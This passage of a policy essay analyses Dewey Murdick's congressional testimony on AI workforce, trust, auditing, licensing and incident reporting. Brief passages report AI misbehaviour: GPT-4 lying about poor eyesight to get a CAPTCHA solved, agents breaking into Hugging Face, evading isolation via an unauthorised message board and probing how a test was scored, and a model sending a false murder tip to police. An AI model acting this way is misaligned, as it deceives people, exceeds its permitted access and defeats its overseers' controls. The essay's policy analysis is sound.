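Education takes years, so Murdick told Congress that it could start a targeted immigration programme for skilled workers right away. Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina cited a CSET finding that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes were from abroad. She said they wanted to stay but immigration law prevented them. Murdick answered that CSET's surveys also showed that people wanted to stay, and blamed bureaucracy for many of the obstacles. He praised Canada for letting a skilled immigrant's family start work on the same day as the immigrant.

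CSET's *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022) found that about 77% of international students who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 were still living there in early 2017. The figure covers all of science and engineering and excludes master's students, who have less time and fewer routes to a permanent visa. The high stay rate suggests that the United States had more to lose by discouraging international doctoral students than to gain by keeping a few more of them.

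Immigration policy has since become more restrictive. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The government later said the charge would not apply to students already in the country who were changing to an H-1B, which exempted most of the people Ross and Murdick were discussing. A change to the H-1B lottery in February 2026 affects them more, because it favours jobs that pay well for their occupation and area, and new graduates usually start near the bottom of that scale. The number of new international students at American universities fell by 17% in autumn 2025, according to the Institute of International Education.

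### Jobs for beginners

More training helps only if employers want to hire the people who complete it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers did much better. AI is a plausible cause, since it can do much of the routine coding that companies used to give beginners. But technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and the two effects are hard to separate.

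Demand for people who develop AI, by contrast, has risen. Advertisements for these jobs dipped in 2023, but Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 331,445 in 2025, about a fifth of all those published since 2010. The totals don't show how many were open to beginners.

Together these findings weaken the case for teaching large numbers of people basic programming and make a short certificate look like a poor route to a first technical job. The case for training specialists is still fairly strong. But specialists start out as beginners, so if companies stop hiring beginners, the country may run short of specialists later, no matter how many courses it offers.

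Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that nobody in the United States has detailed, up-to-date and impartial data on how AI is affecting workers. The monitoring system Murdick wanted would have supplied some of that data, because it would have tracked where skilled people go to work after their education.

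### Learning when to trust AI

Murdick expected the use of AI over the next decade to depend on human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems work together and the person knows when to rely on the system. Murdick described three ways this can fail:

- **Too much trust.** A driver follows satellite navigation into a lake.
- **Too little trust.** A worker ignores a useful system and misses a large gain in productivity.
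- **Manipulation.** A system influences a person in order to achieve some goal. In a test before its release, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

He also mentioned a Belgian man who died by suicide, allegedly after encouragement from a chatbot called Eliza. This case fits his description of manipulation less well, because a chatbot can seriously harm a vulnerable person by agreeing with them, without pursuing any goal.

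His remedy was good design, testing and a lot of training. Firefighters and soldiers train together until they know what a teammate will do, and he told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that doctors should spend a similar amount of time with AI systems. He said he had learned by using ChatGPT where it helped and where it tended to make things up. Jay Obernolte, a California congressman who disliked the term "trustworthy AI" because it gives software human qualities, preferred how Murdick described the problem.

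The comparison with soldiers is limited because a colleague's habits change slowly, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Users then have to relearn where the chatbot fails. Training people to recognise manipulation is even harder, because a system that adapts to its user may not repeat a recognisable mistake.

Experiments only modestly support the idea that training teaches people when to trust AI. At *Advanced Technology* (2023), a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs where Murdick testified, Senator Mitt Romney mentioned a study in which management consultants with access to AI mostly did better work than those without it. The study, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), also included a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants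 without AI solved it about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received a short lesson on using it. The lesson may have made consultants more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the experiment can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

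Changing the software's design may work better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them stop and think, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw the AI's answer. People liked the most effective designs least. None of these experiments tested Murdick's recommendation of long practice with one particular system and regular feedback on its mistakes.

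### A licence to use AI

In September 2023 Murdick suggested to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that people might need a licence to use some AI models, as they do to drive a car. The licence would show that a person had learned how to work with the system and when not to believe it. He thought the government already knew how to run such a scheme. This proposal differs from licensing the AI systems themselves, which would put the burden on developers.

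One driving test covers most cars because they are similar. AI models differ more, so a better comparison might be with airline pilots, who need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft. Separate qualifications would suit a hospital's diagnostic system, which has known users and an employer who can check their training. They would work badly for a general chatbot, because the same user may ask about both medicine and tax. The government also couldn't easily enforce a licence for models that anyone can download.

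Licensing could also hinder AI literacy. Murdick learned the limits of ChatGPT by using it, and other people will need the same chance. Licensing only systems that can seriously harm others would avoid most of this problem.

### Teaching students to work with AI

Since leaving CSET, Murdick has worked on the same problem in universities. He studies students' use of AI and helps build Georgetown's Academic Innovation Network, which develops new courses and ways of teaching.

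In Georgetown University's *A Q&A with Dewey Murdick, Leader of Georgetown's New AI Learning Incubator*, Murdick said that students used to learn skills one step at a time, but can now produce advanced work with AI almost from the start. He wants them to develop real expertise from that higher starting point rather than come to depend on tools they don't understand. He planned to begin by listening to students and teachers, and to ask employers how well graduates were prepared. In May 2026 the university's teaching centre, one of his partners in the network, presented findings from student focus groups on AI. Georgetown University (2026) described the students as thoughtful about ethics and practical about their future.

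An experiment supports his worry about dependence. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided the harm.

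Murdick wants new assessments that distinguish skill with a tool from real understanding. An exam without AI, like the one in Turkey, measures understanding, but graduates will mostly work in jobs where they can use AI. An examiner could test the judgement Murdick described to Congress by giving students AI answers that contain some errors and seeing which ones they accept.

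## Testing AI systems, recording harm and assigning oversight

Training people to use AI systems well can't fix a faulty system. Murdick thought companies released too much software without thorough testing, and that the government knew too little about the harm that resulted. In September 2023 he advised the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs to first collect reports of harm, then strengthen outside auditors, then find out what powers agencies already have, and finally fill the gaps, perhaps with a new agency. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND who testified beside him, thought one gap was already obvious: no part of the government had clear authority to stop a company from releasing an AI system likely to get millions of people killed.

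### Which threats come first

Murdick asked the senators to judge each threat by who might carry it out, how severe it would be and how much time was left to plan. AI-assisted crime came first because the tools already existed. Criminals could use AI to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, or to buy drug-making chemicals without alerting the police. He also expected small hostile groups to do much of their damage through cyberattacks, since every new AI system gives attackers another target. That forecast looks good, given that Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

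Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break the encryption that protects government secrets. Murdick wrote that this might be decades away, but he told the senators that changing the encryption was an extremely high priority.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the reasoning as a sum. Suppose information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a code-breaking computer is *z* years away. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early, because an adversary can store messages now and read them later. If information must stay secret for 25 years and replacing the encryption takes 10, a computer 30 years away is already a problem. NIST published its first three finished standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024.

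Murdick put superintelligent AI last. He said that such systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them, so the government should fund research and watch for signs of change. *Enabling Principles for AI Governance* (2024), by CSET fellow Owen Daniels and Murdick, later sorted harms into four groups: harms that have already happened, probable harms from known risks, harms that further study of existing systems might uncover, and speculative harms such as human extinction.

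These groups are ordered by the strength of the evidence for each harm, which is useful for deciding what to regulate today. But a catastrophe that has never happened stays in the last group however bad it would be, so a government that addressed the groups in order could act too late to prevent it.

### What reports, audits and a list of powers can show

Senator Romney asked how the government could get from no safeguards to the ones the witnesses wanted. Murdick began with incident reporting, which means collecting records of harm caused by AI systems. Daniels and Murdick wanted companies to report some incidents by law and others voluntarily, and the public to be able to report too. They suggested starting with deaths, major property damage and harm to children, and putting agencies independent of AI developers in charge.

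Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But they are a poor guide to how common a failure is, because popular systems produce more reports and companies that look harder for problems find more of them.

Some harms are never reported. Murdick's example was the algorithms that courts use in sentencing, some of which estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A defendant whose score is too high has no way of knowing, but an auditor might find the error by comparing thousands of scores with what later happened. Murdick therefore wanted more third-party audits, in which someone other than the developer or user examines a system, and more red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail. He thought Congress's audit office, private companies and civil society groups could all do this work.

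Outsiders find problems that developers miss. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a team at Twitter working on the ethics of its algorithms, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that members of the public found a flaw in the company's photo-cropping program when Twitter invited them to examine it. The program tended to cut out anyone wearing camouflage, which her team had not thought to check. She wanted legal protection for outside researchers because companies often threaten to sue them.

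Murdick wanted a catalogue of the powers that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration already had over AI, because reports and audits don't show who can act on a problem. To his knowledge, nobody had completed one. CSET's Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels argued that existing powers suit AI because no single set of rules could cover all its uses. A useful catalogue would also record each agency's staff and equipment, since an agency may have power over an AI system but be unable to test it.

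A new agency could then handle whatever was left. Murdick had seen government organisations start up, and he warned that a new one makes mistakes if it gets too much money at once and struggles if Congress gives it a little and then forgets about it. He suggested releasing the money in stages as the organisation met clear goals.

The order of these steps has one practical flaw. At least part of the catalogue has to come first, because an agency can't require incident reports without the legal power to do so. This can work, as it has in road safety, where the federal traffic safety agency has used its existing powers since 2021 to make companies report crashes involving automated driving systems. No federal agency has a comparable system for general chatbots.

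### Too little testing and too little liability

In his House testimony, Murdick contrasted software with food, drugs and finance. He described a range from releasing software with little testing to putting it through something like a clinical trial, and said the United States was at one extreme. He did not say where it should be. The right place probably depends on the use, since a tool that suggests film titles doesn't need a clinical trial. Unlike a drug, software also changes after its release. Daniels and Murdick suggested that regulators could require some high-risk systems to be retested after an update, much as the Food and Drug Administration keeps evaluating pacemakers.

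Murdick also wanted to change who pays when software causes harm. Companies often use licence agreements to escape responsibility for almost any fault. He told the senators that settling who is liable could change how companies behave without Congress having to respond to every new product. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test more carefully, and it usually knows more about its product than a regulator.

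Liability works best for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace. It is a weak defence against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, and victims may struggle to prove that an AI system caused their loss. Licence agreements matter less when the victim never agreed to one.

A revised European Union product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that an attack by its AI agents was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

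### Licensing, registration and checks before release

Alstott wanted the government to act earlier, while a company was still building its model. He proposed that owners of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, report them to the government and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. Independent assessors would examine the most powerful models before, during and after training. The government could hold back a dangerous model, much as it reviews rocket launches to protect people on the ground.

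Jason Matheny, RAND's president and CSET's founding director, had made similar proposals to the House three months earlier. He suggested safety tests before release and reports on training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by a computer). He proposed enforcing them without a new agency. The government buys a lot of cloud computing, so its contracts could oblige providers to require safety tests from every company that trains a large model on their machines.

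Representative Zoe Lofgren of California was wary of licensing because she doubted that Congress knew enough to decide which companies should get permission when even developers did not fully understand their models. Registration would let the government see what companies were building, and outside auditors could examine it. Chowdhury thought licensing might make sense above a certain number of users, but not for students experimenting with a model.

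Murdick was undecided about licensing. He asked which agencies should have the power, how long the change would take and how to pay for it. He also worried about regulatory capture, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Daniels and Murdick later explained that capture is expensive to avoid because the government needs a large, skilled staff of its own to test models without relying on the companies. They suggested that avoiding capture might matter less if the aim is only to reduce risk, but a captured agency may not do that either.

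In a CSET post, *Exploring the Frontier of AI Safety and Governance*, Murdick came closer to Alstott's view. He first compared new AI models to spacecraft. Developers would register a model before or during training, report new abilities as they found them, and accept an independent audit if those abilities met certain risk criteria. His second comparison was to a garden with both harmless and venomous snakes. Testers would run standard checks for known dangers, such as help with money laundering, and look for new ones by other means. Automated checks would take few resources but would miss some dangers.

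Murdick thought some models, probably including open ones, would have to be withdrawn after testers found new dangers, but he admitted that nobody knew how to do this. That is a serious problem for his preference for small steps followed by corrections. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Learning after release is reasonable when mistakes can be reversed, but Alstott had the better argument for cases where they can't.

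President Biden adopted much of the RAND approach in an executive order the following month, including reporting of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later used the same threshold in a state law. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. Daniels and Murdick had warned in 2024 that better algorithms might bring progress with less computing power. A rule based on operation counts therefore needs regular revision or a second test based on what the model can do.

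CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* compares five recent American plans for overseeing the most advanced AI and finds no consensus on which techniques to use.

### The dispute over biological weapons

Alstott and Murdick disagreed most clearly about biology. Alstott said existing AI could help terrorists plan and carry out an attack that would cause a pandemic, and that lack of expert knowledge had been the last barrier. Murdick thought the information barrier was already extremely low. News reports had described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students got chatbots to help with questions about pandemics. He wrote that the students could have found the same material online, and that chatbots were a convenience rather than a major change.

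He preferred to control physical materials. Companies that make custom DNA did not have to screen orders, and he wanted Congress to require them to. Alstott wanted that too, so in practice they disagreed about whether the government should also check AI models.

Murdick's argument does not account for the difference between finding information and being able to use it. A chatbot that answers questions and corrects mistakes might help people who could not make progress with a textbook, but measuring how much it helps requires an experiment.

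RAND tested planning and reported in January 2024 that the plans of teams with a language model were no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. Hong and colleagues (2026) then tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly giving 153 novices in a real laboratory either AI help or only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without it, and the difference was not significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

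This supports Murdick for novices using models from mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about people with scientific training or about later models. Developers have become more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. By September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist. Two months later it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for new ones.

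These judgements don't contradict the trial, because the standards of proof are different. Hong and colleagues looked for a benefit large enough to measure, while a cautious developer adds safeguards when it can't rule out the danger.

The remedy Murdick proposed remains incomplete. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy.

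### Old laws and a new Supreme Court ruling

In June 2024 the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* made it riskier to rely on agencies' existing powers. It ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now interpret such laws themselves. FedScoop reported that Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, used AI as an example of a subject that Congress would want experts to decide.

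In *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts to regulate*, Murdick and Daniels (2024) still advised agencies to use their existing powers before seeking new regulations. They also wanted judges to learn more about AI. Their advice makes sense because Congress rarely passes technology laws, but it depends on judges agreeing that laws written long before modern AI apply to it. A catalogue of agencies' powers should therefore note how clearly the law supports each one.

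The ruling may matter less than they feared. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* notes that the Supreme Court had not used the doctrine to decide a case since 2016, and predicts that the effects will take years to appear. Congress can also state in a new law that an agency may settle certain details.

Murdick and Daniels proposed a phased amnesty for companies that report their own failures. Murdick and Vogel added detail in 2025 by comparing the idea with aviation. Companies would have to report high-risk incidents and could report others confidentially without fear of punishment. AI systems would also have something like a flight recorder, so investigators could find out what went wrong.

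In American aviation, pilots send voluntary reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's critique of an AI incident reporting system called SAFE, argues for a similar approach that keeps the reports confidential but publishes the lessons. The company involved could correct errors but would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe.

Amnesty for companies that report harm works against Murdick's call for more liability. Victims lose their claim if a report protects the company from lawsuits, but without that protection, lawyers will advise the company to say as little as possible. A sensible compromise would protect companies that report promptly from government penalties but still let victims sue.

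### What the United States has now

There is still no general federal duty to report AI incidents, but some states have gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour limit. The EU also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

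The Biden administration set up a testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. Daniels and Murdick called the institute promising but possibly short of resources. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and competition with other countries.

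A June 2026 executive order then called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called this licensing in practice.

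Outsiders can't easily judge how well the framework works because the administration has refused to publish it, as Leicht also notes in *Locked Down*. Alstott and Matheny got something like the pre-release check they had asked for. Murdick's questions about who holds the power and how to prevent capture are still open, and secrecy makes them harder to answer. Companies can't prepare for a test without knowing its standards, and the public can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally.

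### How much time was left

Romney also asked how much time there was. Murdick said there was no time to lose in collecting reports of harm. He said "I think we got some time there" about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but added that he did not want to minimise the threat. In the next period, he expected AI systems that would respond to people's requests, without the independence of machines in films.

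AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

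This is still far from Skynet, and Murdick was right that there was some time. But he had treated superhuman intelligence, independent action and reach into the physical world as one distant threat, and independent action arrived first, less than three years after the hearing. A monitoring system designed to detect only all three together would have missed it.

A smaller case supports his urgency about incident reports. Also in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report what had happened, a delay they called unacceptable. California's law probably would not have required a report, because it focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Aviation's voluntary reporting system collects near misses of this kind, in which nobody gets hurt but the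 same fault could do more damage next time.
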